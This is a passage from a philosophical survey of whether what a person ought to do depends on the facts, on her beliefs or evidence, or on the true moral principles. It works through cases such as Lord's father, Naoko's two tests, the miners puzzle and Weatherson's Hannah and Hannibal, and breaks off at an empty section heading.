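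Ross saw part of this point in 1939, when he noted in *The General Nature of What Is Right* that we often ask what we ought to do well before we have to do it. Ross thought that an agent with time to spare should aim at whatever would seem most likely to succeed once he had considered the matter as fully as time allowed, rather than act on his first impression.

The account excludes some things that Jill could easily find out. If the laboratory had sent its letter in an envelope that looked like advertising, she might have had no reason to open it. The letter's contents would then not count, even though a glance at them would enable her to cure John.

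### How far a person's reach extends

Zimmerman has moved towards a narrower view of what bears on how a person ought to act. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he looked to the evidence that a person can and, in some sense, ought to use. Smith then described a doctor called Harry, who does not know how likely each of his three treatments is to succeed or to result in the patient losing a limb. A reliable colleague tells him only that the treatment with the least bad worst outcome does not have the highest expectable value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still choose that treatment, and Zimmerman came to agree. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, he later counted only the degrees of confidence that the agent actually has and is justified in having.

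The reviewer shows how strange the results can be. Suppose an innocent defendant's lawyer has refuted the prosecution's case, but unconscious racial bias keeps the jurors from seeing this. Most of us would say that the defendant has a right to an acquittal. On Zimmerman's later view, we must first set aside the jurors' unjustified beliefs and then ask which verdict their remaining beliefs support.

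The case of the stubborn doctor raises the same problem. Her belief that A is the cure does not count, because it is unjustified. She would be justified in believing that B is the cure, but she has never formed that belief, so it does not count either. It is therefore no longer clear that she ought to give B, even though the case was meant to be a reason for preferring evidence to belief.

Other perspectivists, by contrast, such as John Gibbons and Errol Lord, think that what a person ought to do depends on what she is in a position to know, whether or not she knows it. Fassio explains in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration* that, for Lord, a person is in a position to know something if she would come to know it by attending to her beliefs or experiences and forming a belief in the right way. Gibbons thinks that what she ought to do can also depend on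 some facts that she is to blame for not knowing.

Fassio quotes an example of Lord's about a father who is reading a magazine at breakfast. His wife, ten feet away, tells him clearly that her schedule is unusual that day and that he will have to pick up their son from school, which she normally does. The father is just absorbed enough in the magazine not to take in what she says, so he goes on believing that he does not need to go, and nobody picks the boy up on time. He has no belief that he should go, and Lord does not think he has any other attitude or experience that indicates it. But Lord holds that as soon as his wife has spoken, the father ought to pick up his son, because he was in a position to know what she said.

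One might reply that the father's real failure was that he didn't listen to his wife, which he had good reason to do. Lord answers that the verdict is the same even if the father had no reason to listen to anything she said, and supports this with cases in which strangers provide unexpected information. The verdict is less obvious in these cases.

Timing is also a problem, because by the afternoon his wife has long since stopped speaking, and he cannot recover the message by attending to his present experience. If he still ought to go to the school, that is because he should have known, as Gibbons might say, or because he would have known if he had listened when he should have.

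Lord's view makes it harder, but not impossible, to escape a duty by refusing to think. Someone who burns the laboratory's letter is no longer in a position to know what it said. We can say that she ought not to have burned it, but as Fassio points out, it still sounds odd that a person can change what she ought to do just by arranging to lose the evidence. Someone who forgot why she should keep her promises would not be free to break them as a result.

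Thomson's later test is the widest, because it takes in whatever some human being could know. Joseph Raz set a narrower limit, on which a fact is not a reason for people who cannot know it, even if others can. The table applies several standards to three cases: Lord's father just after his wife has spoken, the doctor with two pills, and the man in Day's End whose light switch burned his neighbour.

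| Facts that count | The father | The doctor with two pills | The light switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent believes, or justifiably believes | Need not pick up his son | Ought to give A | May flip it |
| What the agent is in a position to know | Ought to pick him up | Ought to give A | May flip it |
| What some human being could know | Ought to pick him up | Ought to give B | May flip it |
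| Everything | Ought to pick him up | Ought to give B | Ought not to flip it |

Widening access creates a problem that is not shown in the table. Jill cannot tell which of her two dangerous drugs is the cure, but presumably a chemist could. This fact can then count on Thomson's test, so Jill ought to give the cure. A perspectivist who thinks she ought to give the safe drug needs a much narrower standard of access. It is a separate question whether a person can always tell what her own evidence is, even on the narrow views.

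### Facts that a person can reach only separately

Fassio has found a problem for any view that counts facts a person could know but does not. A person can be in a position to know one thing and in a position to know another without being in a position to know both, sometimes because of limited time or attention and sometimes because of logic. In an example by Sven Rosenkranz, a woman is standing in front of a bougainvillea with exactly seven blossoms. She could easily count them, but she knows that she has no interest in doing so. She is in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, and also that she does not know this. But she can never know both, because knowing the first would make the second false.

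Suppose facts of this kind bear on what somebody should do. Naoko is a doctor whose patient is rapidly getting worse. She has just received the results of two tests but has time to read and interpret only one. She must prescribe exactly one of three treatments.

- The result of the first test (F1), taken alone, decisively supports treatment X.
- The result of the second test (F2), taken alone, decisively supports treatment Y.
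- The two results together show with near certainty that the patient has a very rare disease, and decisively support treatment Z.

Fassio considers five answers to the question of which treatment Naoko ought to prescribe, and rejects them all. One answer is that she ought to prescribe Z. Every fact that would make this true is available to her, so the answer seems to fit the view as stated. But she cannot put the facts together, and she could prescribe Z only by a wild guess. Perspectivists generally think that a reason must be able to guide the person who has it, and the combined results cannot guide Naoko.

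Perhaps Naoko ought to prescribe X, because she can learn F1, and also ought to prescribe Y, because she can learn F2. If so, she cannot do everything she ought to do, and most perspectivists deny that this ever happens. She also cannot discover that she has two duties, unlike someone who has made two incompatible promises and can see that they conflict.

Nothing she has access to supports the view that she may prescribe either X or Y, though that view sounds more reasonable. The first result favours X and counts decisively against Y, and the second does the reverse.

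Such cases seem common enough, though a perspectivist might deny that they can arise. Fassio imagines a paramedic searching an ambulance for its one roll of bandage. The roll comes into view, but in her hurry she does not recognize it. She is in a position to know that it is in front of her, which is a decisive reason to pick it up. She is also in a position to know that she has not noticed it there, which is a decisive reason to look somewhere else. Fassio recalls being in similar situations as a Red Cross volunteer.

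An anonymous referee suggested the most promising answer. Given what Naoko already knows, she presumably must read one of the results. Until she does, she may choose either treatment. After that, she ought to prescribe the one that the result supports. This resembles the views of Kiesewetter and Zimmerman, and Fassio concedes that it handles Naoko's case rather well.

The objection to it uses the father in Lord's example. Suppose he already knew enough to have a duty to listen to his wife. Then what she said bears on what he ought to do. But he also knows that he has not heard her say anything, and that if she says nothing he should not go to the school. What she said and the fact that he has heard nothing support opposite courses of action. He cannot know both, because once he knew what she had said, it would no longer be true that he had heard nothing.

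This is less convincing than Naoko's case. The father's silent breakfast is a reason to stay at home only because it suggests that his wife said nothing, but she did say something. Together, the two facts support going to the school, as her message does by itself. Unlike Naoko, he could therefore do what all the facts support for a reason he can grasp. A perspectivist could use this difference to defend the father's duty, but would need a principled account of when one fact within a person's reach cancels another.

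Objectivists avoid this problem because they can say that Naoko ought to prescribe Z. Views based only on a person's actual, coherent degrees of confidence also avoid it, because a test result she has not read does not count. This is an advantage of Zimmerman's narrower view, although the same feature made it hard for him to say what the jury or the stubborn doctor ought to do.

Fassio does not think the problem refutes the wider views. He thinks their defenders' best hope is to accept that a person can have duties she could not discover and that could not guide her. But many perspectivists rejected objectivism because it has that consequence.

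## The view that "ought" has more than one sense

Perhaps objectivists and perspectivists use "ought" in different senses and are both right. Derek Parfit distinguished three senses, and defined each as what you ought to do, in the ordinary sense, on a certain assumption. For the fact-relative sense, the assumption is that you know all the relevant facts; for the belief-relative sense, that your beliefs are true; and for the evidence-relative sense, that the beliefs your evidence supports are true.

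The doctor with two pills ought to give B in the fact-relative sense and A in the other two. The stubborn doctor, who refused to believe a sound report that B was the cure, ought to give A only in the belief-relative sense. Once we distinguish these senses, it is hard to see what remains to argue about.

Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, calls philosophers who think "ought" has more than one sense Dividers, and those who argue about what people ought to do, without qualification, Debaters. In one of his examples, from American football, the San Francisco 49ers recruited the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi in 2000 when they could have had Tom Brady. Carmazzi never played a regular-season game for them, and Brady became one of the greatest players in the sport's history. The 49ers should have chosen Brady given how things turned out, but not given what anybody could have known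 at the time. Someone who insisted that only one of these judgments could be correct would seem to have missed the point.

Reasons divide in the same way. In *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?*, Wodak (2017) imagines that Anna has a disease that a blue pill would cure, but that she believes only a red pill would cure it. She has an objective reason to take the blue pill and a subjective reason to take the red one.

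### What each "ought" is for

New senses of a word are easy to invent, so Dividers need to show that theirs are useful. Richard Yetter Chappell, in the blog essay *Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2010), gives each sense a different role. Suppose a demon will kill ten prisoners unless Sally frees them by pressing one of three buttons. Button A will free all ten and button B will free nobody, but she cannot tell which is which. Button C will certainly free nine.

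In the objective sense of "ought", Sally ought to press A, the best decision given the facts and the one a fully informed adviser would recommend. In what Chappell calls the rational sense, she ought to press C, and we use this sense to assess how well she decides. If the demon were going to play again tomorrow, we would want somebody who pressed C to be in charge rather than a gambler, even one who had won. The rational "ought" also seems to be the one that matters for praise and blame, though Chappell allows that a person might be reasonably mistaken about what rationality requires.

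Chappell sees less value in a belief-relative "ought" that a person can always follow. In Holly Smith's example, Allison knows "in her heart of hearts" that her daughter has a learning disability but cannot bring herself to face it, and she refuses a test that would help. Smith thinks Allison does what is subjectively right, since she cannot consciously use what she knows. Chappell answers that an instruction manual telling Allison to refuse would contain bad advice. Someone who wants a global catastrophe "ought" to start a nuclear war in the sense that doing so would serve that aim, but nobody should do it.

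Sepielli connects the two main senses by defining what you subjectively ought to do as your best attempt at doing what you have objective reason to do. An objectivist might say that this makes the subjective "ought" unnecessary, just as an investor can ask which strategy is the best attempt to make money without a concept of "subjective money". Sepielli replies that asking which action is the best attempt is the same as asking what you subjectively ought to do.

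Trying one's best does not always mean choosing the act most likely to succeed, as the case of Jill's three drugs showed. Philosophers who discuss the senses of "ought" often use Parfit's mine case, which also has three options.

### The miners

A flood threatens 100 miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. You have no idea which. You can block one shaft, which will save everybody if the miners are in it and drown everybody if they are not. If you block neither, both shafts will partly flood and 10 miners will die.

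| | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose the miners are in shaft A. A Divider will say that you objectively ought to block A and subjectively ought to block neither shaft. This seems right, but it causes trouble for Parfit's definitions. Your evidence supports the belief that the miners are in one of the shafts, with an even chance of each, and that belief is accurate. Supposing that everything you believe is true, you would still have decisive objective reason to block the shaft they are in. Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, criticises definitions of this kind and argues that subjective obligations depend on the weight of a person's subjective reasons, as objective obligations depend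 on the weight of objective ones. A Divider can then treat the even chance of drowning everyone as a weighty subjective reason against blocking either shaft.

### A puzzle about "if"

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, use a version with ten miners, one of whom will die if both shafts stay open. They point out that the following claims all seem true:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
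2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
4. They are in A or in B.

Modus ponens lets us infer *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*. If the miners are in A, we can use it to infer that we ought to block A, and if they are in B, that we ought to block B. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the claim that we ought to block neither.

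A shorter argument reaches an even stranger conclusion. We ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that we ought to block A. But if the miners are in A, we ought to block A. Therefore, they are not in A. This argument must be flawed, because ethical reasoning alone cannot establish where the miners are.

An objectivist will deny that we ought to block neither shaft. A perspectivist can deny the two conditionals and accept only weaker ones, on which we ought to block a shaft if we *know* that the miners are in it. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider this a real loss, because people who are thinking about what to do find the original conditionals natural. Dividers can keep both the conditionals and the claim that we ought to block neither shaft. They can say that "ought" is objective in the conditionals and subjective in the claim, so that no contradiction follows.

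Kolodny and MacFarlane object that two senses are not enough. Suppose a hydrologist arrives who does not know where the miners are but knows more about the water. If we try to block A, the sandbags will collapse and one miner will die, wherever the miners are. Blocking B, or blocking neither, will save all ten or kill all ten, depending on where they are. The hydrologist says that we ought to block A. This "ought" is neither objective, since blocking A is certainly not the best choice given all the facts, nor relative to our own evidence, which favours leaving both shafts open. We therefore need a third sense, and we could go on inventing experts who require further senses. Jackson had already complained of an "annoying profusion" of oughts.

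Their own solution is to reject modus ponens. Let *i* be the set of possibilities that our information leaves open. They hold that an "ought" sentence is true or false only relative to such a set, and that "if" temporarily shrinks the set. In simple cases, "if *p*, we ought to do X" is true relative to *i* when "we ought to do X" is true relative to the part of *i* in which *p* holds. When we suppose that the miners are in A, we set aside every possibility in which they are in B. Relative to the possibilities that remain, we ought to block A, so "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true. But "we ought to block A" is false relative to *i*, even if the miners are in A, because supposing that they are there does not give us the information that they are.

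On this view, the exceptions to modus ponens are limited. Modus ponens is safe when we know that the "if" clause is true, because then supposing it changes nothing. It is also safe in an argument such as "If the miners are in shaft A, they have a jackhammer", since whether they have one does not depend on anybody's information. Similar problems arise without "ought". If you are in an office with the blinds down, you can accept that the streets might not be wet, and that if it is raining, they must be wet, but you cannot conclude that it is not raining. In *Miners and Modals*, Boylan finds close analogues of the miners puzzle that concern only what is likely to be true, so the puzzle cannot be merely a product of confusion about ethics.

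Other philosophers think we can explain the case less drastically. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that an adequate solution need not give up modus ponens. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that we can keep modus ponens if we correctly understand what it is for a conclusion to follow from premises, but then presents a new counterexample to the rule. Caso (2026) returns to the problem in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, so it is still under discussion. On most of these proposals, the meaning of "ought" involves a body of information, but they leave open whose information that is.

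### Contextualism and relativism

Contextualists think that "ought" has one meaning but that the context of use determines which information is relevant. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, hold that every claim about what someone ought to do is relative to a body of information and to a standard or end. The objective "ought" is the limiting case in which the information includes every truth. This accounts for the case of the hydrologist, and for similar cases with other experts, without giving the word a new sense each time.

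This view has trouble explaining disagreement. If someone in Miami says "It is warm here" and someone in Anchorage replies "No, it isn't warm here", they have not contradicted each other. Suppose a man at the mine concludes that he ought to block neither shaft. A physicist then arrives who knows that the miners are in A, and she tells him, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If his claim concerned only his own information, it was true, and she has not contradicted it. If it concerned all the information that anyone might bring, he was not justified in making it.

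Björnsson and Finlay suggest a compromise, on which he was talking about what he ought to do given the best information he would have by the time he had to act. His claim was then reasonable but false. They admit the odd result that the physicist makes his claim false by helping him, since it would have been true if she had kept quiet. They think this does no harm, because his aim was to save the miners, which her information helps him do, and not to have true beliefs about what he ought to do.

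The compromise does not cover a physicist who watches him on closed-circuit television and cannot contact him. She would still say, "No, he ought to block shaft A." Björnsson and Finlay answer that words like "no" and "true" do not always apply to what the other person said. If I say I was told that Sally stole the money, and you reply, "Yes, that's true, she did", you are agreeing that she stole it, not that I was told so. In the same way, the physicist is rejecting what the man's words would have meant if he had had her information.

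The example is good, but the comparison is imperfect. You could also reply "Yes, you were told that", though it would be a strange thing to care about. The physicist cannot easily say "Yes, that's true, but he ought to block shaft A", which sounds like a contradiction unless she adds "given what he knows". Contextualists must therefore say that when we call a claim about what someone ought to do false, we are often not judging the claim the speaker made.

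Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer relativism, which avoids this problem. On their view, the man and the physicist are both assessing the proposition that he ought to block neither shaft, and its truth depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. It is true relative to his information and false relative to hers, so she can reject exactly what he said. The drawback is that no further fact makes one of them right and the other wrong, and somebody who knew still more could reject her answer too.

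Björnsson and Finlay also deny that relativism explains why the man should listen to the physicist. He already knows that, relative to the miners' own information, he ought to block whichever shaft they are in, but knowing this doesn't help him. The relativist still has to explain why he should care what is true relative to the physicist's information. The explanation is presumably that the man wants to save lives and she can help, which is also what the contextualist says.

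Chappell draws a more sceptical conclusion in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, the blog post replying to Graham. When we ask what someone ought to do, we seem to mean what they ought to do relative to the relevant evidence. But no fact settles which evidence is relevant, and people assess the same remark by different evidence. Chappell therefore suspects that the deliberative question is ill-formed.

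A Debater need not accept this, because how English speakers use "ought" is a separate question from which information a person should go by when she decides. Björnsson and Finlay answer the second question by saying she should go by the best information she can get before she has to act, which is close to Kiesewetter's perspectivism.

### One question and one answer

Most Debaters reject the idea of separate senses because, as Kiesewetter argued about the doctor with two pills, a person who is deciding asks a single question and needs a single answer. In Zimmerman's case, the facts, Jill's beliefs and her evidence each favour a different drug, and she asks a well-informed friend for help. The friend tells her that objectively she ought to give the first, subjectively the second and prospectively the third. Jill complains that the friend is prevaricating, because she wants to know which drug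 she is obliged to give, "period".

Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, explains why a further distinction will not help Jill. Suppose she asks what she ought to do all things considered. If a Divider replies that this phrase also has an objective and a subjective sense, she faces the same problem again. Unless some "ought" has only one sense, she can never finish deliberating in a way that allows her to make a rational decision. Fox lists Graham, Kiesewetter, Errol Lord, and Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting among the many philosophers who agree that there must be such an "ought", though they disagree about whether it depends on the agent's perspective.

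Sepielli replies that the two senses never conflict from the agent's point of view. If I am sure that I objectively ought to do something, I can do it, and the subjective question need not arise. If I am unsure what I objectively ought to do, my thoughts about it do not point me towards any particular act, so I follow my judgment about what I subjectively ought to do.

Sepielli also finds no conflict when he imagines being in Jill's position in the three-drug case, even though she is sure that she objectively ought not to give the safe drug. To conclude that she subjectively ought to give it, she must already have taken into account that it is not the best drug for her patient. If she then asked whether to follow the objective or the subjective "ought", she would be weighing that fact twice.

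This seems a fair description of how such a decision feels, but it also seems to help the perspectivist. If an uncertain agent should always decide by the subjective "ought", then it looks like the deliberative "ought" under another name. Chappell also comes close to saying this, in holding that a conscientious person should settle her deliberation by working out what she subjectively ought to do. The Divider can still insist that the objective "ought" is genuine and useful, and most perspectivists would probably not object, so long as nobody claims that it answers Jill's question.

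Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, agrees with the Debaters that Jill has a further question but denies that it is about what she ought to do in any sense. Suppose we try to single out one "ought" as the one that counts by citing a descriptive fact, such as that people usually follow it. That fact is irrelevant, because Jill is not asking what people usually do. If we say instead that it is the right one to follow, a Divider can ask whether we mean objectively or subjectively right. Jackson described the "ought" he was interested in as the one "most immediately relevant to action", and Risberg thinks "relevant" raises the same difficulty.

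Risberg's main argument is a thought experiment in which you can prevent great suffering by telling a lie. Suppose you know that lying is always forbidden, and that you ought to tell the truth in every sense of "ought", including the moral and all-things-considered senses. You might tell the truth, decide to lie even though you ought not to, or remain undecided. If it makes sense to be undecided when you know everything about what you ought to do, your question must be about something else. Risberg calls it the question of what to do, and thinks that we answer it by forming an intention, not a belief, and that it has no true answer.

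If this is right, the single-question objection no longer counts against the Dividers. Jill has only one question, but no theory of "ought" answers it, so the word can have any number of senses. Objectivists and perspectivists would also be wrong to think that the truth about "ought" could settle a decision by itself.

But the thought experiment shows less than this. A person can believe that she ought to tell the truth and still hesitate, just as she can believe that smoking will kill her and still light a cigarette. Enkrasia makes such hesitation irrational, not impossible. A Debater can say that the disputed "ought" is the one a rational person cannot keep hesitating about once she has decided what it requires. We might also doubt whether someone who thinks it outrageous to tell the truth really believes that, all things considered, she ought to. Risberg would answer that the rule against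 hesitating is one more norm, and that we can ask whether to follow it. We can, but it does not follow that this question differs from the question of what we ought to do.

### The new miners puzzle

Sepielli's reply assumed that if you are sure you objectively ought to do something, you cannot coherently think that you subjectively ought not to do it. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue that the miners case refutes this. It was already known that you can know you objectively ought not to leave both shafts open, even though you subjectively ought to. They claim that there is also something you know you objectively ought to do, even though you subjectively ought not to do it.

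Their argument uses a principle called upward monotonicity. If you ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, then you ought to do Y. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France. In the miners case, you know that you objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B. Since blocking either one entails blocking a shaft, you can work out that you objectively ought to block a shaft, even without knowing where the miners are. Subjectively, though, you ought not to block either shaft.

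The principle has odd consequences. As the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out, it implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. Muñoz and Spencer reply that this may sound wrong only because it suggests that burning the letter would be acceptable. They also observe that "You don't have to wear a tie or scarf" clearly implies "You don't have to wear a tie." We should expect this if the principle holds, because anyone who had to wear a tie would have to wear a tie or scarf.

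Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a more serious counterexample. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which is worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter thought he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer say that the miners case is different, because the objective "ought" depends on what you should do given full knowledge, and with full knowledge you would block the correct shaft.

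Chappell replies that this changes the situation. You do not have full knowledge, and what would happen if you blocked a shaft depends on which one you would block. If you would guess wrong, blocking a shaft would kill a hundred people, so it can't be true that you objectively ought to do it. Similarly, a gambler should not play a slot machine just because some way of pulling the lever would win, if the way he would actually pull it would lose. Since you don't know which shaft you would block, you don't know that you objectively ought to block one, so the case does not refute Sepielli's assumption.

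This reply also has an unwelcome consequence. In another of Jackson's examples, raising both hands would do great good, raising neither would be acceptable, and raising only the left would be a disaster. A malicious man plans to raise only his left hand, but he ought to raise both. On Chappell's view, it does not follow that he ought to raise his left hand, even though he can raise both and cannot do so without raising the left. Many philosophers find this absurd. Chappell accepts it and regards the dispute as largely about which use of "ought" is more helpful. If so, Muñoz and Spencer have refuted the authority of the objective "ought" only on their own use of the word.

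They could also keep most of Sepielli's assumption by limiting it to fully specific acts, such as blocking shaft A, but they think this would exclude too much. Suppose an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and you do not know which. You must choose which cave your rescue team will visit first and whether to send snowmobiles. If the team goes to the wrong cave first, 50 climbers will die before it reaches them. Without snowmobiles, another 10 will die on the way down.

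| | Saved if you choose the right cave | Saved if you choose the wrong cave |
|---|---|---|
| With snowmobiles | 100 | 50 |
| Without snowmobiles | 90 | 40 |

You know that you objectively ought to send snowmobiles, and in this case you should, even though "send snowmobiles" is not a fully specific act. Muñoz and Spencer use the value of the outcomes to explain why this case differs from the miners case. Sending snowmobiles saves ten more people whichever cave you choose, whereas blocking a shaft may save either ten more people than blocking neither or ninety fewer. They conclude that we are guided by knowledge of which outcomes are better, and that the objective "ought" has no authority of its own.

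Muñoz and Spencer themselves point out that this explanation needs a qualification. Suppose your record shows that, because of some unconscious desire, you pick the wrong cave 90 per cent of the time when you send snowmobiles and half the time when you do not. You can then expect to save 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 climbers with snowmobiles and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 without them. So you should leave the snowmobiles behind, although they would help at either cave. Whether you should send them depends partly on which cave you would then choose, much as Chappell says that whether you should block a shaft depends on which one you would block.

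## The view that true moral principles bind people who cannot know them

The rescuers at the mine do not know which shaft the miners are in, but they know it would be terrible to let them drown. Other people have all the relevant information but are mistaken about what matters. A father may know that he is saving for his son's education and not his daughter's, and sincerely believe that this is how a good father behaves. According to externalism about moral principles, he ought to do what the true principles require, even if he has never had any reason to believe them.

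In the 2014 paper, Weatherson defines the view to cover belief as well as action, and to apply even to people with misleading evidence about the correct norms.

Russell finds two formulations of the view in Weatherson's later book. The first is that the *most important* standards for evaluating people and their actions are typically external to them. The second, which Weatherson calls the core idea, is that moral norms do not depend on what a person thinks they are or on what she should think they are.

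These are different claims. The first leaves room for less important standards that do depend on a person's own principles, although Weatherson also says that there is nothing good about upholding bad ones. The second leaves room for norms that mention moral beliefs but do not depend on anyone's believing the norms themselves. Russell points out that "Do not blame people who had good reason to think they were acting rightly" mentions what people should think about morality, yet could hold whatever anyone thinks of it. By the same reasoning, the core idea would allow Ross's 1939 view that we ought to do what we think is our duty. Weatherson clearly means to reject views like Ross's, so we should take him to mean that a person's opinions about what makes acts right do not help make her acts right.

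### The same odds with different verdicts

Harman calls her allied view Actualism because, on this view, even what a person subjectively should do usually depends on which moral theory is actually true, not on which one that person believes.

Two of Harman's cases involve the same probabilities. Barbara, a police officer with poor aim, has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90 per cent sure that the range is empty, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Obviously she should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Lately he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speaker does not dispute any non-moral facts, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the speaker is mistaken.

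If a small chance of doing something gravely wrong were enough to stop Barbara, it should apparently stop Bob too. But Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue to drive. If he refused, Sue could reasonably resent it, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk. The chance of shooting somebody is what matters in Barbara's case, and Bob's case involves no comparable danger.

Harman recognises that moral caution sometimes seems right. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 per cent sure that he has a duty to beat slaves who disobey him, but some abolitionist speeches have left him with a 10 per cent suspicion that this is deeply wrong. Everyone in the debate thinks he should not beat them. Harman's explanation is that Bernard knows he would be beating captives who work for him without pay. This seems a better explanation than his suspicion, because it would apply equally if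 he had not heard the speeches.

Harman says "usually" because a moral belief can be evidence about ordinary facts. For example, Betsy does not know what a red button does. An adviser whose sound moral views she shares is 90 per cent sure that Betsy has a minor duty to press it and 10 per cent sure that pressing it would be gravely wrong. Betsy can infer that pressing the button might kill or injure someone, so she should not press it.

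Ben hears the same words from an adviser about a button that will send a bill to the governor before a deadline. The bill provides for either hurricane relief or gay marriage, and both men mistakenly think that allowing gay marriage would be gravely wrong. Ben can infer that the bill is probably for hurricane relief. Since both bills are in fact good, Harman concludes that Ben should press the button.

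The exception leads to a strange result in the case of Arthur. An oracle tells him that he has a moral duty to press a green button. Arthur has many bad moral views, so he infers that the button does one of several things he approves of, all of which are wrong. According to Actualism, he should not press it, even though the oracle has told him the truth. Harman suggests that it may seem less strange to blame Arthur for pressing the button if he is also to blame for the beliefs behind his inference. The difficulty remains, because it would be sensible for a man with bad values to trust a reliable oracle, and Actualism implies that he should not.

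### Living up to one's own principles

A simple alternative to externalism is that what matters most is following your own principles. Weatherson's main example against it, as Russell reports, is Robespierre, the architect of the Terror during the French Revolution, who followed his principles and executed people on flimsy pretexts. Weatherson also invents a villain called Antoine. Pranksters threaten to prank 101 people unless Antoine pranks a particular member of that group, and he concludes that the right response is to kill the pranksters. It would plainly have been better for both men to do the right thing than to follow their own principles.

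These examples show that following one's principles is not what matters most, but it could still have some value. One might think that a sincere fanatic is better in one respect than a man who commits the same murders for money. Weatherson answers that we should wish Robespierre had been more of a hypocrite. Russell replies that hypocrisy may be a vice only in people who fail to live up to good principles. Similarly, a promise to do something horrendous may create no duty, though other promises do.

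Weatherson can condemn people who betray good principles without appealing to hypocrisy. He says that we should conform to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field's 2020 review of the book). A harder case for him is someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway, when eating meat is in fact permissible, because this person has violated no true principle. In the 2014 paper, Weatherson called him a hypocrite and added that a person who does what he believes to be wrong for a tastier lunch reveals a bad character. By 2019, according to his own summary of the book, Weatherson thought that externalism undermines the idea that hypocrisy is a vice. He could still say that such a person is likely to do something actually wrong before long.

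### Principles it is rational to accept

Weatherson raises a dilemma for the proposal that people should follow the principles it is rational for them to accept, whether or not they do accept them. Russell sets it out using Antoine. Suppose that Antoine's belief about the pranksters fits with everything else he thinks, including his belief that the evidence supports it. If the belief is therefore rational, the new rule requires him to kill them, just as the old one did. If it is still irrational, because his evidence does not really support killing anyone, then Antoine has to meet a standard of evidence that he may not recognise, which is already a kind of externalism.

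The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Mason takes a reasonable agent's understanding of value as the standard, but does not let each agent decide what is reasonable. And a view based on what the evidence actually supports still differs from Weatherson's when the evidence is misleading. If a woman's teachers, neighbours and books all endorse a false principle, and she has every reason to trust them, then on the evidence-based view she may have to follow it, whereas Weatherson thinks she ought to follow the true one. His dilemma shows that internalists need some standard that holds whatever people think of it, but not that this standard consists of the true moral principles.

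Externalists could deny that such a woman is possible. Harman has considered the idea that nobody can be justifiably certain of a moral view that requires deeply wrong acts. If so, the two views would hardly ever disagree about people who are certain they must do something terrible. But Harman does not rely on this idea, and Weatherson's definition explicitly covers people with misleading evidence.

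Russell thinks Weatherson has overlooked a middle way between what a person thinks her evidence supports and what it does support. Descartes, in letters to Princess Elizabeth that Weatherson discusses, described the good person as one who makes a good-faith effort to do the best she can. Robespierre did not do the best he could, because he ignored what was obvious. Antoine probably did not either, because he gave the matter too little thought. Russell can therefore criticise both without holding them to principles they had no way of discovering.

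This works only if fanatics have always been negligent. Harman denies that they have, because ethics is hard. Some people, Harman argues, think about it as much as anyone else, listen to the arguments and still reach appalling convictions. Russell also uses the idea mainly to say when people are blameless, and allows that externalism may be true of wrongness even if it is false of blame. Many externalists could accept that, but Weatherson cannot, because he holds that anyone who does wrong is at least somewhat blameworthy.

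### Hannah and Hannibal

Weatherson's most direct argument for his own position compares two people who harm their families. Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant for their anniversary. She has no reason to expect a problem, but the restaurant received bad supplies that day, and her spouse becomes very ill. Hannibal, whom Weatherson borrows from Harman, is a 1950s father with the sexist attitudes typical of the time. He builds up a good college fund for his son but none for his daughter, so she cannot afford college.

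Later, both find out they were mistaken. Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but has nothing to reproach herself for, while Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed. Weatherson thinks the simplest explanation is that Hannibal did something wrong and Hannah did not. But the usual distinction between objective and subjective wrongness does not separate them, since both made things worse and both did what was good according to their own beliefs. We need a third standard, which judges people by their beliefs about ordinary facts together with the true moral principles.

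| Standard | Hannah | Hannibal |
|---|---|---|
| The actual facts and the true principles | Wrong | Wrong |
| The agent's beliefs about both | Right | Right |
| The agent's beliefs about the facts, and the true principles | Right | Wrong |

Only the status in the last row matches how Hannah and Hannibal should feel. Weatherson describes this status as neither wholly objective, because it implies no reproach for Hannah, nor wholly subjective, because it does imply reproach for Hannibal.

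The comparison works well against the view that sincere moral belief is enough to make an act right, but other views can explain it too. An objectivist like Graham can say that both acted wrongly and that only Hannibal is to blame. Someone who thinks that what we ought to do depends on our evidence about morality can reply that Hannah could not have known about the food, whereas Hannibal had a daughter at home who wanted the same chances as her brother. The cases differ both in whether the mistake was about morality and in how easily each person could have discovered it.

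To test Weatherson's explanation, we would need a father whose evidence actually supported treating his daughter worse. Weatherson comes close to addressing this when he says that the number of people who shared Hannibal's attitudes is irrelevant. Other people's beliefs are some evidence, even about morality, but most of us do not think they make what Hannibal did any better.

### Whether there is a further question about Bob

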